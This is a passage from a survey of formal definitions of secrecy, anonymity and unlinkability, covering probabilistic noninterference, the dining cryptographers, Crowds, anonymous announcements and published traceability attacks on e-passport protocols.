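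Nondeducibility on strategies compares only what Lucy could see under Heidi's different strategies, not how probable it is. The exclusive-or machine fails both conditions. If Heidi uses it to send 1011, Lucy is certain to see 1011, but if Heidi types without looking at the random bits, Lucy sees 1011 with probability 1/16.

Suppose instead that the machine shows Heidi a hint about each random bit, and the hint is right three times out of four. If she uses the hint as she previously used the bit itself, Lucy sees the message bit with probability 3/4. Because any hint may be wrong, Lucy may see either bit whatever strategy Heidi follows, so the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies but fails probabilistic noninterference. Heidi can make the signal more reliable by sending each bit three times and having Lucy take the majority, which is right about 84% of the time.

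Gray and Syverson also state their definition in terms of knowledge. A system is secure if, whenever Lucy is about to receive some output with probability r, she already knows that its probability is r.

Security requires Lucy to know the probability of her next output. She does not know Heidi's strategy, so she knows this probability only if it is the same under every strategy that Heidi might be following. In the exclusive-or machine, the next bit is certain to be 1 if Heidi is signalling a 1, and has probability 1/2 of being 1 if she is typing blindly. Lucy cannot tell which Heidi is doing, so she does not know the probability, and Heidi can use its dependence on her strategy to send Lucy information. If the machine never shows Heidi the random bit, the probability is always 1/2, and Lucy knows this from the design.

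Gray and Syverson use "Lucy" to represent all the low users and programs together. A system can therefore be useful even if Lucy can already predict its outputs this well, because one low user can still learn from a database what another low user entered.

They prove that this condition is equivalent to probabilistic noninterference. The condition concerns only the next output, but this is enough because the probability of a longer sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

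### Protecting a strategy and protecting a secret

Probabilistic noninterference requires that Heidi's strategy have no influence on what Lucy is likely to see. Halpern and O'Neill prove that it is equivalent to two conditions on what Lucy learns. The first is that Lucy obtains no evidence about Heidi's strategy. The second is that Heidi maintains probabilistic secrecy of her strategy under every probability distribution over strategies that makes hers independent of Lucy's.

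For strategies, then, forbidding influence is equivalent to forbidding learning. The strategy is fixed at the start and is independent of Lucy's strategy, so her observations can be correlated with it only if it affects them.

Adding probabilities to noninterference does not solve the problem of McLean's leaky key generator. In a random version of the example, a machine shows Heidi a random cryptographic key and repeats it to Lucy one tick later. The machine satisfies probabilistic noninterference because nothing Heidi does changes the probability of any key appearing on Lucy's screen, but Lucy still learns the key.

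This machine fails a stronger condition, which Gray and Syverson introduced because it is easier to verify. The condition is equivalent to a more concrete version of McLean's Flow Model. It requires that Lucy always know the probability that someone who had seen everything on every channel would assign to her next output. The machine fails because such a person would know the key one tick before Lucy does.

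If the machine instead shows the key to Heidi and Lucy at the same tick, nobody could have predicted Lucy's output from earlier events, so the machine passes even the stronger condition. Probabilistic synchronous secrecy with an information function that picks out Heidi's key rejects both machines, because Lucy's probability for the key depends on what she sees. The definitions disagree because noninterference protects Heidi's actions rather than the information she holds, so a designer who needs to protect a key has to specify that explicitly.

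Gray and Syverson acknowledge that they had verified only toy systems. They think real systems are too complex to be completely free of covert channels and so cannot meet their definition. They intend it as an ideal that more practical definitions can relax by allowing limited flows of information.

### Plausibility measures

The possibilistic and probabilistic definitions are similar because both are special cases of a more general one. A plausibility measure assigns each set of possibilities a value at least as high as that of any of its subsets, on a scale that may be only partly ordered. Halpern and O'Neill define plausibilistic secrecy by requiring that the plausibility of each of Heidi's states be the same whatever Lucy has seen. If the scale has only the values "impossible" and "possible", this is the possibilistic definition, and if the values are probabilities, it is the probabilistic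 one. A set of probability measures can also be treated as a single plausibility measure. The main theorems still hold if the scale has operations that behave enough like addition and multiplication, although symmetry also requires multiplication to be commutative. For the cosmic ray example, Halpern and O'Neill suggest a scale with three values: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and likely. "Bob typed apple" is then likely if Alice sees "apple" and very unlikely if she sees another word, so the system fails the definition without anyone estimating ε.

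### What remains for possibilistic definitions

Sometimes there are no probabilities even for the machine's own behaviour. In the one-bit cipher, suppose the key depends on when another program interrupts the machine, rather than on a coin toss. The message still satisfies nondeducibility. One could apply the probabilistic definition by treating the key as another unmodelled choice and requiring secrecy for every probability it might have. The cipher then fails because the key might be 0 in 99 cases out of 100, and in general this approach does not count noise of unknown probability as protection.

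The stricter verdict is safer if the observer is an adversary who can study the machine. An adversary who watches it for a month may learn how the other program usually behaves, even if the designer never learned this. The possibilistic verdict still guarantees that Lucy cannot be certain of the message, which may be enough if, for example, she needs proof.

If everything possible has a positive probability, a system that fails possibilistic secrecy also fails probabilistic secrecy, whatever the exact probabilities are, but a system that passes may still fail the probabilistic test. When one of Heidi's states is incompatible with something Lucy might see, Lucy gives that state probability zero after that observation and a positive probability in some other situation. A designer can therefore look for such incompatibilities first and reject a system without estimating any probabilities.

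On a deterministic machine, nondeducibility on strategies and probabilistic noninterference are equivalent. Once the users have chosen their strategies, each observation Lucy might make has a probability of 0 or 1. It is therefore equally probable under all of Heidi's strategies exactly when it is possible under all of them or under none.

The probabilistic definitions also have a weakness that the possibilistic ones lack, because they require exact equality. If the cosmic ray strikes with probability 0.99999, Alice's probability for the word she sees rises only from 0.001 to about 0.00101, yet the system fails, just as it does when the ray almost never strikes. Physical sources of random bits are unlikely to be perfectly fair, so requiring equality rules out nearly every real device. Later definitions avoid this by limiting the size of the leak, measured in bits.

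## Anonymity, 1988–2025

The definitions so far cover secrecy about what an agent does, sees or plans, whereas anonymity hides only who did something. An anonymous donor wants the charity to get the money, and an anonymous reviewer wants the author to read the review, so everyone may learn that somebody acted and what the action was. Noninterference would forbid this, because the action has to affect what observers see. A definition of anonymity has to allow that effect and still keep observers from tracing it to one person.

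### Three cryptographers at dinner

*The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) describes three cryptographers whose waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay for their dinner anonymously. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to find out whether it is the NSA, without identifying the payer if it is one of them.

Each pair among Alice, Bob and Carol tosses a fair coin that only those two can see, so each person sees two of the three coins. Each then says aloud whether her two coins are the "same" or "different", except that a payer says the opposite of what she sees. If an odd number of them say "different", one of the three paid; otherwise the NSA paid.

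This works because each coin counts towards two people's answers. If heads is 0 and tails is 1, a truthful answer is the exclusive-or of two coins, and when the three answers are combined, every coin cancels out and leaves 0. A single payer changes one answer and turns the total into 1. (Two payers would cancel each other out, and the table would wrongly conclude that the NSA had paid.)

Suppose Alice paid and the coins fall as follows.

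| Person | Coins | Truthful answer | Says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | heads (with Bob), tails (with Carol) | different | same |
| Bob | heads (with Alice), heads (with Carol) | same | same |
| Carol | tails (with Alice), heads (with Bob) | different | different |

One person said "different", so everyone knows that a cryptographer paid. Bob knows that he did not, so it was Alice or Carol. To find out which, he would need to see the coin that Alice and Carol share.

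| Hidden coin | Alice's truthful answer | Carol's truthful answer | Who said the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | same | same | Carol |
| Tails | different | different | Alice |

The coin Alice and Carol share is fair, so what Bob has heard favours neither of them. Carol can't see the coin Alice and Bob share, so she can't tell which of them paid. If it is heads, Alice paid, and if it is tails, Bob did. An outsider who sees no coins can't rule out any of the three, because each of the four sets of answers with an odd number of "different"s has probability 1/4 whoever paid.

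Chaum compares the hidden coins to a one-time pad, but one whose bits always add up to 0, so the total still gets through.

The same method works for larger groups and longer messages. In each round, a person inverts her answer to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. Not every pair has to share coins. People can hide among each other, and so belong to the same anonymity set, if a chain of shared coins that the observer can't see connects them. Chaum proves that the observer learns nothing about the set's members except whether the number of inversions among them is odd or even.

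Suppose five people sit in a circle and share coins only with their neighbours. One person alone learns nothing about the others. But Bob's two neighbours have each seen one of his two coins, so if they pool what they know, his anonymity set contains only him and they can read everything he sends. If every pair shares a coin instead, all four of the others must cooperate to expose Bob, and no protocol could protect him from that.

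The proof also assumes that everyone hears the same answers, which is easy to ensure at a dinner table. In *Unconditional Sender and Recipient Untraceability in Spite of Active Attacks*, Waidner objects that no algorithm can provide such a reliable broadcast network with unconditional security.

### Anonymity in terms of knowledge

Halpern and O'Neill (2005), in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, define anonymity with the same runs, points and information sets they used for secrecy. Let θ(i, a) mean that agent i has performed action a or will perform it later, and let j be the observer.

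- Minimal anonymity: j never knows θ(i, a).
- Total anonymity: whenever θ(i, a) is true, j considers it possible that any given agent other than j performs a.
- Anonymity up to a set: whenever θ(i, a) is true, j considers it possible that any given member of the set performs a.
- k-anonymity: whenever θ(i, a) is true, there are at least k agents who, for all j knows, may perform a. They can be different agents in different runs.

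In the dining cryptographers problem, Alice's payment is anonymous up to {Alice, Carol} with respect to Bob, and up to all three cryptographers with respect to an outsider.

The words "or will perform it later" matter. Suppose Bob receives a signal whenever Alice is about to donate, but never finds out when she has done so. He never knows that she has already donated, so the definition that Halpern and O'Neill presented at a conference in 2003, which covered only past actions, would count her as anonymous. But he does know that she donates at some point, which is what she wanted to hide.

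Total anonymity implies minimal anonymity only under two conditions. First, there must be at least three agents. If Alice and Bob are the only agents and Alice leaves dirty dishes, total anonymity requires Bob to consider it possible that Alice left them, which he does even when he is certain she did. Second, the action must happen at most once in a run. If Bob knows that all of his roommates left dirty dishes, he considers it possible that each of them did, so total anonymity holds even though none of them is minimally anonymous.

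Anonymity and total secrecy overlap, but neither implies the other. Under total secrecy, the observer never learns any non-trivial fact local to the protected agent. If Alice's own state determines whether she pays, and the answer is not settled in advance, "Alice pays" is such a fact, so total secrecy gives her minimal anonymity. It does not give her total anonymity. If everyone knows that Carol left her wallet at home, an observer can rule Carol out even when Alice's state is perfectly secret, because "Carol did not pay" is not a fact about Alice's state. Conversely, an anonymous payer may have no other secrets.

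### Interchangeable events

Steve Schneider and Abraham Sidiropoulos defined anonymity in 1996 without mentioning knowledge. They used CSP, a formal language that describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. As Halpern and O'Neill explain the definition, one chooses a set of events to make anonymous, such as "Alice gives" and "Bob gives". The system is strongly anonymous if, in any possible sequence, replacing any of these events with another from the set yields another possible sequence.

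In one of their examples, either of two people may give to a charity, which then thanks the donor. Alice would give $5 and Bob would give $10, so there are two possible sequences:

1. Alice gives, $5, thanks.
2. Bob gives, $10, thanks.

Replacing "Alice gives" with "Bob gives" in the first sequence produces one where Bob gives $5, which can't happen, so the system is not strongly anonymous. This is expected, since anyone who sees the amount knows the donor. Schneider and Sidiropoulos modeled observers who see less by removing the events they can't see from the sequences. If the amounts are removed, the two events are interchangeable and the system is strongly anonymous.

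Halpern and O'Neill prove that if the action can happen only once, strong anonymity is equivalent to anonymity up to the set of possible donors, for an observer who sees everything except which of the anonymous events occurred. Existing software can check the CSP version automatically, and Schneider and Sidiropoulos used such software on variants of the dining cryptographers. The knowledge version is easier to adapt to unusual observers, such as someone with a faulty memory or a blurred view, because only the observer's local state has to change, whereas the CSP version needs an operation on sequences that has the same effect.

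Paul Syverson and Stuart Stubblebine had already used a logic of knowledge for anonymity in 1999. They gave axioms for reasoning about what an observer can infer from its log of events, but no model of systems in which to check the axioms. One of their definitions requires that the observer suspect at least k agents, including the one who acted. Halpern and O'Neill equate this with (k − 1)-anonymity, but by their own definition it seems to be k-anonymity, because the agent who acted counts as one of the k.

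### When one suspect stands out

All of these definitions are possibilistic, so they share the weakness shown by the biased coin. Suppose there are 102 agents, and Bob assigns probability 0.99 to Alice having performed an action and 0.0001 to each of the 100 others having performed it. Alice still has total anonymity. That may be enough for her if she only wants nobody to be able to prove that she did it, but most people in her position would want more.

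Halpern and O'Neill call an action by agent i α-anonymous if, whenever i performs it, the observer assigns a probability below α to i having done so. If the condition also applied when i had not performed the action, it would limit how much the observer could suspect an innocent agent.

A low probability of having acted doesn't always make an agent anonymous. Suppose there are 1,002 agents, and Bob assigns probability 0.1 to Alice having acted and 0.0009 to each of the 1,000 others. He thinks she is probably innocent, but also more than a hundred times as likely to have acted as anyone else. A stricter definition requires the observer's probability to be the same for every member of the anonymity set. A slightly weaker one requires only that nobody in the set be less likely to have acted than the person who did.

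### Crowds

Reiter and Rubin used degrees of anonymity in *Crowds* (1998) to describe a working system for browsing the web. A member's computer sends each request to a randomly chosen member of a crowd, possibly itself. Whoever receives the request forwards it to a random member with probability p and otherwise submits it to the web site. The site sees only the last member on the path, who is equally likely to be anyone in the crowd. To the site, the sender is therefore "beyond suspicion", meaning she appears no more likely than any other potential sender to have originated the request.

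Members of the crowd may also be spies who pool what they see. When a request reaches one of them, they know who passed it on, and they can suspect that person of having started it. Reiter and Rubin aim for "probable innocence", which means that the suspect appears no more likely to be the originator than not to be. With n members, of whom c are spies, the condition is

n ≥ (p / (p − 1/2)) × (c + 1), where p > 1/2.

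If p = 3/4, this simplifies to n ≥ 3(c + 1), so a crowd with three spies needs at least twelve members.

One can check that case directly. Alice starts a request in a crowd of twelve, three of whom are spies.

1. Each time someone picks a member at random, the pick is a spy with probability 1/4. With probability 3/4 it is one of the nine honest members, who forwards the request with probability 3/4. So the request goes on to another random pick with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.
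2. Let q be the probability that the request ever reaches a spy. Then q = 1/4 + (9/16)q, which gives q = 4/7.
3. Alice's own first pick is a spy with probability 1/4. Among the paths that reach a spy, the proportion on which this happens is (1/4) / (4/7) = 7/16.
4. On the other 9/16, the member who hands the request to the first spy is equally likely to be any of the nine honest members. Alice is one of them, so this adds 1/16.

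The spies therefore receive the request from Alice with probability 7/16 + 1/16 = 1/2, which is exactly the limit. With eleven members, this probability would be about 0.52. Raising p reduces the number of members required, to just over eight as p approaches 1, but lengthens the paths.

Each of the other eight honest members hands Alice's request to the spies with probability only 1/16. If all nine were equally likely to start requests, the spies would believe with probability 1/2 that the member who handed them a request had started it, making that member eight times as likely to be the originator as any other honest member. A sender can therefore have probable innocence and still be the most likely originator.

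The Crowds protocol cannot hide that Alice is the sender from an eavesdropper who watches all the traffic to and from her computer, because the eavesdropper sees the computer send a request it never received. If the crowd is large, though, the protocol will probably hide which web site the request is for. It cannot hide Alice from the site if her request contains her name.

### Detection and confidence

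The informal definition of probable innocence concerns what the spies believe, so Halpern and O'Neill interpret it as α-anonymity with α = 1/2. But Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2005), in *Probable Innocence Revisited*, noticed that the property proved for Crowds instead limits the probability that the originator is the one who hands the request to a spy, given that a spy receives it. That probability depends only on the protocol and the number of spies, whereas the spies' beliefs also depend on how likely each member was to make the request.

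In the crowd of twelve, suppose the spies know that Alice makes 90% of all requests to a certain web site, and the eight other honest members make the rest. When Alice hands them a request for that site, the probability that she started it is

(0.9 × 1/2) / (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/16) ≈ 0.986.

A protocol can work as promised and still leave spies nearly certain who acted. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi think that a protocol's correctness should not depend on what its users intend to do, so they look for a definition that limits both the chance of detection and the spies' confidence without assuming anything about the users' habits. If the users are equally likely to act, this definition is similar to Halpern and O'Neill's.

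They also prove that no protocol can guarantee probable innocence over unlimited repetitions unless it leaks nothing about who acted. Suppose Alice hands the spies two requests that they know came from the same person along independent paths. If the nine honest members were equally likely at first to be the originator, the probability that it is Alice is now 8/9. Crowds reduces this danger by sending all of a member's requests along one path. Repetition is harmful because the spies can link two requests to one sender, which is itself a breach.

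### Comparing probabilities before and after

No protocol can make every suspect equally likely if some were more likely to begin with. Halpern and O'Neill give the example of a $5,000,000 donation to Cornell University. Few people could afford it, and some of them have known ties to Cornell. Halpern and O'Neill could also make fairly good guesses about which committee members had written the anonymous reviews of their own paper. They conclude that a donor or reviewer can reasonably ask only that the process reveal nothing observers did not already know.

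An action is conditionally anonymous if, whenever the observer j knows that someone other than j performs a,

j's probability that i performs a = P(i performs a | someone other than j performs a).

The probability on the right is the one that held before j observed anything. It has to be conditional on the donation having happened, because j may have thought a $5,000,000 donation very unlikely beforehand. News of the donation raises the probability that each possible donor made it, without reducing anyone's anonymity.

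Suppose Alice is known to be generous, so that if one of the three cryptographers paid, the probability is 0.8 that it was Alice, 0.1 that it was Bob and 0.1 that it was Carol. An outsider who hears an odd number of "different"s should still assign these probabilities. If Bob didn't pay, he knows that, so he should assign 8/9 to Alice and 1/9 to Carol. The protocol achieves this because the coin Bob can't see is equally likely to be heads or tails, which leaves the odds between Alice and Carol at 8 to 1. Chaum proved this for any prior probabilities.

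The protocol needs fair coins to provide conditional anonymity. Suppose the coins land heads nine times out of ten and all three cryptographers were equally likely to pay. In the position described earlier, Bob would assign probability 0.9 to Carol having paid, although Alice actually did. He still can't rule out Alice, so the protocol satisfies every possibilistic definition but not conditional anonymity.

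Conditional anonymity measures what the protocol reveals, which can be very different from how well hidden someone is. If Alice always pays, her payment is conditionally anonymous even though everybody knows she made it. Halpern and O'Neill also let a designer specify another fact that the observer may learn, such as the amount of a donation. In the charity example, if observers may learn that someone gave $10, Bob's gift is conditionally anonymous because that fact alone identifies him. Anyone using the definition must therefore judge separately whether the permitted facts are safe to release.

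### Combining anonymity with privacy

In *An Epistemic Approach to Compositional Reasoning about Anonymity and Privacy*, Tsukada, Sakurada and colleagues (2013) define anonymity (hiding who acted) and privacy (hiding what was done) so that swapping agents and actions turns one definition into the other. An action is anonymous if, for each agent in some set, the observer considers it possible that the agent performed it. An agent's action is private if, for each action in some set, the observer considers it possible that the agent performed it.

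A system that combines both kinds of protection may end up with neither. One example is a members-only bulletin board where people first register pseudonyms and then post articles under them. Suppose the system has only two runs, and an observer can't tell them apart.

| Run | Alice's pseudonym | It posts | Bob's pseudonym | It posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fox | article A | Owl | article B |
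| 2 | Owl | article A | Fox | article B |

Registration is anonymous because either person may be Fox or Owl. Posting is private because Fox and Owl may each have posted either article. But Alice wrote article A in both runs, so the observer knows that she did.

The correlation between the two stages removes the uncertainty. Tsukada and colleagues rule this out with an independence condition. If the observer considers it possible that Alice is Fox, and also that Fox posted article B, the observer must consider it possible that both are true. The two runs violate this condition because Alice is never Fox when Fox posts article B. Adding two more runs, in which Alice writes article B under each of the pseudonyms, makes the system satisfy it.

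If registration and posting are independent, anonymous registration hides who submitted each article, even if everyone can see which pseudonym posted it. Private posting likewise hides what each person submitted, even if everyone knows who is behind each pseudonym. Knowing one stage completely guarantees independence, because that stage then has no uncertainty for the other to cancel.

The same failure can occur with mix servers, which collect messages, disguise them and send them on in a different order. Two servers in a row may each hide which incoming message became which outgoing one, but if the second always reverses the first one's shuffle, the messages come out in their original order. Engineers who chain such servers must therefore ensure that the servers shuffle independently.

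### Unsigned announcements

So far, the action has given no clue to who performed it. But if the action reveals information, only someone who had that information could have performed it. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) considers what people learn when they come into a classroom and find that one of them has written a true statement on the blackboard.

When a member of a group writes an anonymous statement, the group learns the statement and that one of its members knew it. Everyone except the writer also learns that somebody else knew it. A possible world in the formal model therefore has to specify both the facts and the writer. Two worlds look the same to Alice if she could not distinguish their facts before the statement and she is the writer in both or in neither.

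Leaving a statement unsigned may not be enough to hide its author. Suppose only Alice and Carol know a secret, and both of them know this. If Alice reveals it in an unsigned statement, Carol will realize that Alice wrote it. At least three people must know the secret before anyone can reveal it anonymously.

Even three may not be enough if everyone knows that the writer wants to remain anonymous. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all know about a fraud, but Alice isn't sure whether Carol does. Bob and Carol know that Alice is unsure.

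1. For all Alice knows, only she and Bob know about the fraud, and then Bob would recognize her message. So Alice will not write.
2. Bob knows that Alice will not write. If a message appeared that he had not written, he would know that it came from Carol. So Carol will not write either.
3. Only Bob is left, and the others could work out that a message came from him.

Nobody can report the fraud safely, although three people know about it and none of them has done anything to attract suspicion.

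Ågotnes and colleagues call a statement safe if it is true and three agents each know that it is true and safe. They interpret this self-referential definition as an endless series of conditions, in which three agents must know the statement, three must know that three know it, and so on. This resembles common knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Safety is a weaker condition because the three agents can change from one level to the next. For example, Alice may know that a statement is safe without knowing whether the other two people who could write it are Bob and Carol or Bob and Dave.

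If people write only what they know to be safe, it becomes common knowledge that nobody but the writer knows who the writer is. The main result is that such an anonymous announcement gives listeners exactly the same information as a public announcement that the statement is safe. Listeners can therefore rule out every situation in which the statement would not have been safe to write. In one example, all four agents know the statement, but two of them think it possible that only two do. An ordinary unsigned message leaves that situation possible, but a message from someone known to write only what is safe rules it out, because nobody could have written it safely there.

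Listeners who share what they know may still identify a writer who is anonymous under this definition. If only Alice, Bob and Carol could have written a message, and Alice wrote it, Bob suspects Alice or Carol, and Carol suspects Alice or Bob. Once Bob and Carol truthfully tell each other that they did not write it, both know that Alice did. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest extending their account with distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their information.

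## Unlinkability, 2000–2026

An observer who cannot tell who performed any single action may still be able to tell that the same person performed two of them. *Analysing Unlinkability and Anonymity Using the Applied Pi Calculus* (Arapinis, Chothia and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of search queries that the internet company AOL published without users' names. Readers could link the queries that came from the same user, which led to serious breaches of privacy. One query rarely identifies the user, but a few hundred from the same person may mention a street, a surname and an illness.

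Suppose that two unsigned notes appear on a noticeboard, and only Alice or Bob could have written them.

| World | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Alice |
| 2 | Alice | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice |
| 4 | Bob | Bob |

If Lucy, the observer, sees that the handwriting is the same, only worlds 1 and 4 remain possible. Each note still has an anonymity set of two people, but Lucy knows that one person wrote both. If she ever sees Alice write in that hand, she can attribute both notes to Alice.

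### Definitions in terms of relatedness and knowledge

Andreas Pfitzmann and Marit Hansen compiled a terminology for privacy that they revised repeatedly between 2000 and 2010. They define two or more items, such as messages or actions, as unlinkable if an attacker cannot sufficiently distinguish whether the items are related. Ågotnes and colleagues note that some researchers instead use "unlinkability" for hiding who performed an action, which is called anonymity in the previous section.

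The definition can be restated in terms of knowledge. Let S be the statement that some agent i performed both a and b, so that θ(i, a) and θ(i, b) are both true. Then a and b are unlinkable for Lucy if she never knows that S is true and never knows that S is false. In the example, her information set must always include at least one of worlds 1 and 4 and at least one of worlds 2 and 3. She must not know that S is false because, if she knew that the notes had different authors, identifying one author would identify the other. This restatement is possibilistic and considers only whether Lucy is certain, whereas "sufficiently" in the original definition also covers an attacker who is nearly certain.

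Arapinis and colleagues prove that neither anonymity nor unlinkability implies the other, although earlier authors had suggested that unlinkability implies anonymity. Their examples use tags, small radio chips that identify themselves to a reader:

- Every tag sends its identity encrypted under a key that all tags share, and the ciphertext is the same each time. Someone without the key can't read the identity but can recognize the ciphertext, so the tags are anonymous but linkable.
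- Every tag announces its identity openly, but only once in its life. The tags are not anonymous, but no tag ever makes two announcements that anyone could link.

### Recognizing a passport

Since 2004, many countries have issued passports with a radio chip. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes the standard for them, which requires that strangers be unable to use the chip to track its holder. Under the original protocol, Basic Access Control, a reader scans the printed page and derives two keys from the passport number, date of birth and expiry date. The keys never change. The protocol then works as follows:

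1. The reader asks for a challenge, and the passport sends a fresh random number.
2. The reader encrypts this number together with a random number of its own. It adds an authentication code, a checksum that requires the passport's second key.
3. The passport checks the code, then decrypts the message and checks that it contains the right random number. If both checks succeed, it sends an encrypted reply. Otherwise it sends an error.

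*A Traceability Attack Against e-Passports* (Chothia and Smirnov, 2010) showed that an observer without either key can learn something from how a passport rejects a message. If Lucy records the reader's message from one of Alice's border crossings and replays it later, every passport will reject it, but Alice's will do so for a different reason from the others.

| Passport receiving the old message | Authentication code | Random number |
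|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Correct | Out of date |
| Anyone else's | Wrong | Never checked |

French passports sent one error when a replayed message contained an outdated number and another when the message came from a session with a different passport. After Lucy sees the error for an outdated number, the passport in front of her is the one from the recorded session at every point in her information set. She has not learned anything printed or stored in the passport, and may not know the name of its holder, Alice. But if she saw who presented it at the border, she can recognize that person elsewhere.

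Passports from the other countries that Chothia and Smirnov tested gave the same error in both cases but took longer to reject an outdated number, because they had to decrypt the message first. The difference was about 2.8 milliseconds for British passports and 7 for a Russian one. Response times vary, so a single slow reply from a British passport is possible in either case, and a possibilistic definition would miss the leak.

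Chothia and Smirnov estimated that a single comparison of response times would recognize the right British passport with probability 0.916 and mistake another for it with probability 0.015. A positive result multiplies the odds of a match by about 61. If one passport in a thousand passing a doorway is Alice's, a positive result raises the probability that this one is hers to only about 6%, but three in a row raise it above 99% if the tests are independent. Their program took the best of three comparisons and identified the right passport from a set of ten in all 20 trials. Error rates for moving passports were about 10% even after 100 readings. They recommended that all passports send the same error message and take the same time to send it.

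### A trace definition and a stronger one

Arapinis and colleagues began with an international security standard that defines unlinkability as letting a user make multiple uses of a service without others being able to link them. Their basic definition concerns traces, here the sequences of messages that an observer could see. Whenever two messages in a trace come from different sessions of the same user, there must be another trace that looks the same to the observer in which the corresponding two messages do not. The observer therefore never knows that two particular messages came from separate sessions of one user.

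This definition allows an attacker to learn that two of four sessions involved the same passport, as long as she cannot tell which two. She then knows that at least one of the six possible links exists, but does not know that any particular one does.

Strong unlinkability, their stricter definition, rules this out. It compares the real system, where a passport can take part in any number of sessions, with an ideal system where each passport takes part in only one. The ideal system has no sessions to link, so if an observer cannot distinguish the two systems, the real one should not reveal any links either. Arapinis and colleagues prove that strong unlinkability implies the basic kind, but the converse is false. Suppose tags identify themselves over a channel Lucy cannot hear, and the reader may beep when it has seen the same tag twice. Lucy learns from the beep that some tag has come back,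 which cannot happen in the ideal system, but she has no messages from the tags to link.

Even strong unlinkability is weaker in one way than Pfitzmann and Hansen's definition, because it doesn't prevent Lucy from learning that two messages came from different users. The tags that announce themselves only once satisfy strong unlinkability, although anyone who hears two announcements knows that they came from different tags. This hardly matters to a traveller who doesn't want to be followed.

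French passports fail both definitions. Arapinis and colleagues claimed that British passports, which send the same error message for every failure, satisfy the strong definition if timing is ignored. This claim was wrong for a reason that depends on what "cannot distinguish" means.

### Traces and branching choices

Two systems are trace equivalent if every trace of either has a counterpart in the other that looks the same to the observer. Bisimilarity, which strong unlinkability uses, also compares what the systems could still do at each step.

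Two machines each have a start button. After Lucy presses start on the first machine, she can ask for a red light or a green one. The second machine secretly picks a colour when she presses start, and then responds only to a request for that colour. Both machines can produce "start, red" and "start, green", so they are trace equivalent. They are not bisimilar, because after start only the first machine can still produce either colour.

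Bisimilarity can be described as a game between a challenger and a defender. In each round, the challenger makes a move in either of the two systems, and the defender must make a matching move in the other. The challenger wins if the defender has no matching move or if the observer could tell the results apart. The systems are bisimilar if the defender can always prevent the challenger from winning.

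In 2019, Filimonov, Horne and colleagues, in *Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity*, found a winning strategy for the challenger against the British version of the protocol. Its main line is:

| Challenger moves in | Real system | Ideal system |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | Two readers start sessions with the keys of one passport, which sends a random number | Two readers start sessions with the keys of different passports, one of which sends a random number |
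| Ideal system | A reader with the right keys receives the number | The reader with the wrong keys receives the number |
| Real system | The passport accepts the reader's answer | The passport rejects the reader's answer and sends an error |

The defender cannot avoid the error by choosing a better reader in the real system, because both readers there have the right keys. The defender's other replies also lose.

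No single trace distinguishes the real system from the ideal one. The real system's trace contains two requests for a challenge, a random number, a reader's answer and an encrypted reply. The ideal system can produce a trace that looks the same if the random number goes to the reader with the right keys. The challenger wins only by choosing the wrong reader in the ideal system and requiring the real system to match that choice.

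Filimonov and colleagues argue that a real attacker can make this choice. Suppose a reader has scanned the printed page of Alice's passport and Lucy has stopped the session from finishing. If she then relays messages between that reader and a passport she comes across, she learns from an encrypted reply that the passport is Alice's, or from an error that it isn't. Lucy knows which reader she is using, but the trace does not record this.

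Horne and Mauw (2020), in *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity*, acknowledge that the game is needed partly because the model omits whether a reader is near the passport that is answering. In the ideal system, a passport would never accept an answer from a reader that had scanned a different passport for another session. If the observer's record showed which reader had scanned which passport for which session, a single trace in which this happened would reveal that one passport had taken part in both sessions.

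The disagreement is therefore largely about what to include in Lucy's local state. Under trace equivalence, she knows the design and has a record of the messages in one run, and the test is whether the ideal system could have produced that record. This definition already allows her to choose her messages cleverly. Bisimilarity also counts distinctions between branches that the record may not show. This helps when the model omits something she can see, but it can also produce failures that no outsider could detect. Arapinis and colleagues warned of this, and said that only a failure of their basic definition directly implies an attack. When bisimilarity fails, one therefore has to check that Lucy could exploit the failure. A proof of trace equivalence also needs checking, because the traces may not contain everything she sees.

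### Where the dispute stands

The trace-based results also depend on how the protocol is modelled. Filimonov and colleagues report that one automatic tool, APTE, had not finished analysing the British protocol after two days. Another, DEEPSEC, finds an attack on two sessions if the model fixes in advance which passports take part, but none if the sessions may involve either one passport or two, an assumption Filimonov and colleagues consider more realistic.

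Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune (2019), in *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties*, give two conditions that together guarantee unlinkability for any number of sessions and that software can check. The first rules out leaks through the data in messages, and the second rules out leaks through a protocol's control flow, such as the French passport's error messages. According to Filimonov and colleagues, this method proves the British passport protocol unlinkable under trace equivalence, in a model where the observer cannot count reader sessions from their opening requests. An earlier version of the paper called its property "strong unlinkability", which added to the confusion because Arapinis and colleagues had used that name for a different property.

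The proof of trace equivalence is compatible with the failure of bisimilarity, and only the 2010 claim of bisimilarity was false. Arapinis and colleagues wrote that they had checked this claim by hand, but Horne and Mauw trace the claim to a proof by the program ProVerif that succeeded only because of a bug. After the bug was fixed, nobody published a proof or a counterexample until 2019.

Filimonov's group reported the attack to ICAO in June 2019. ICAO replied that the attack would only let someone know that a person had recently passed through a passport check, without disclosing the personal data on the chip. Horne and Mauw agree, but point out that ICAO thereby concedes a breach of unlinkability. They explain that "recently" means for as long as the attacker can keep the reader's session open, which in practice is a short time. An article on science.lu therefore overstated the flaw by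 describing it as letting a device "keep track of" a passport. The replay attack on French passports has no such time limit.

ICAO also said that the problem did not affect the current standard, which includes the newer PACE protocol. Horne and Mauw found that PACE fails strong unlinkability too, through a similar strategy. They now favour a definition in which the observer can tell which session each message belongs to, so that the model reflects what an attacker can do.

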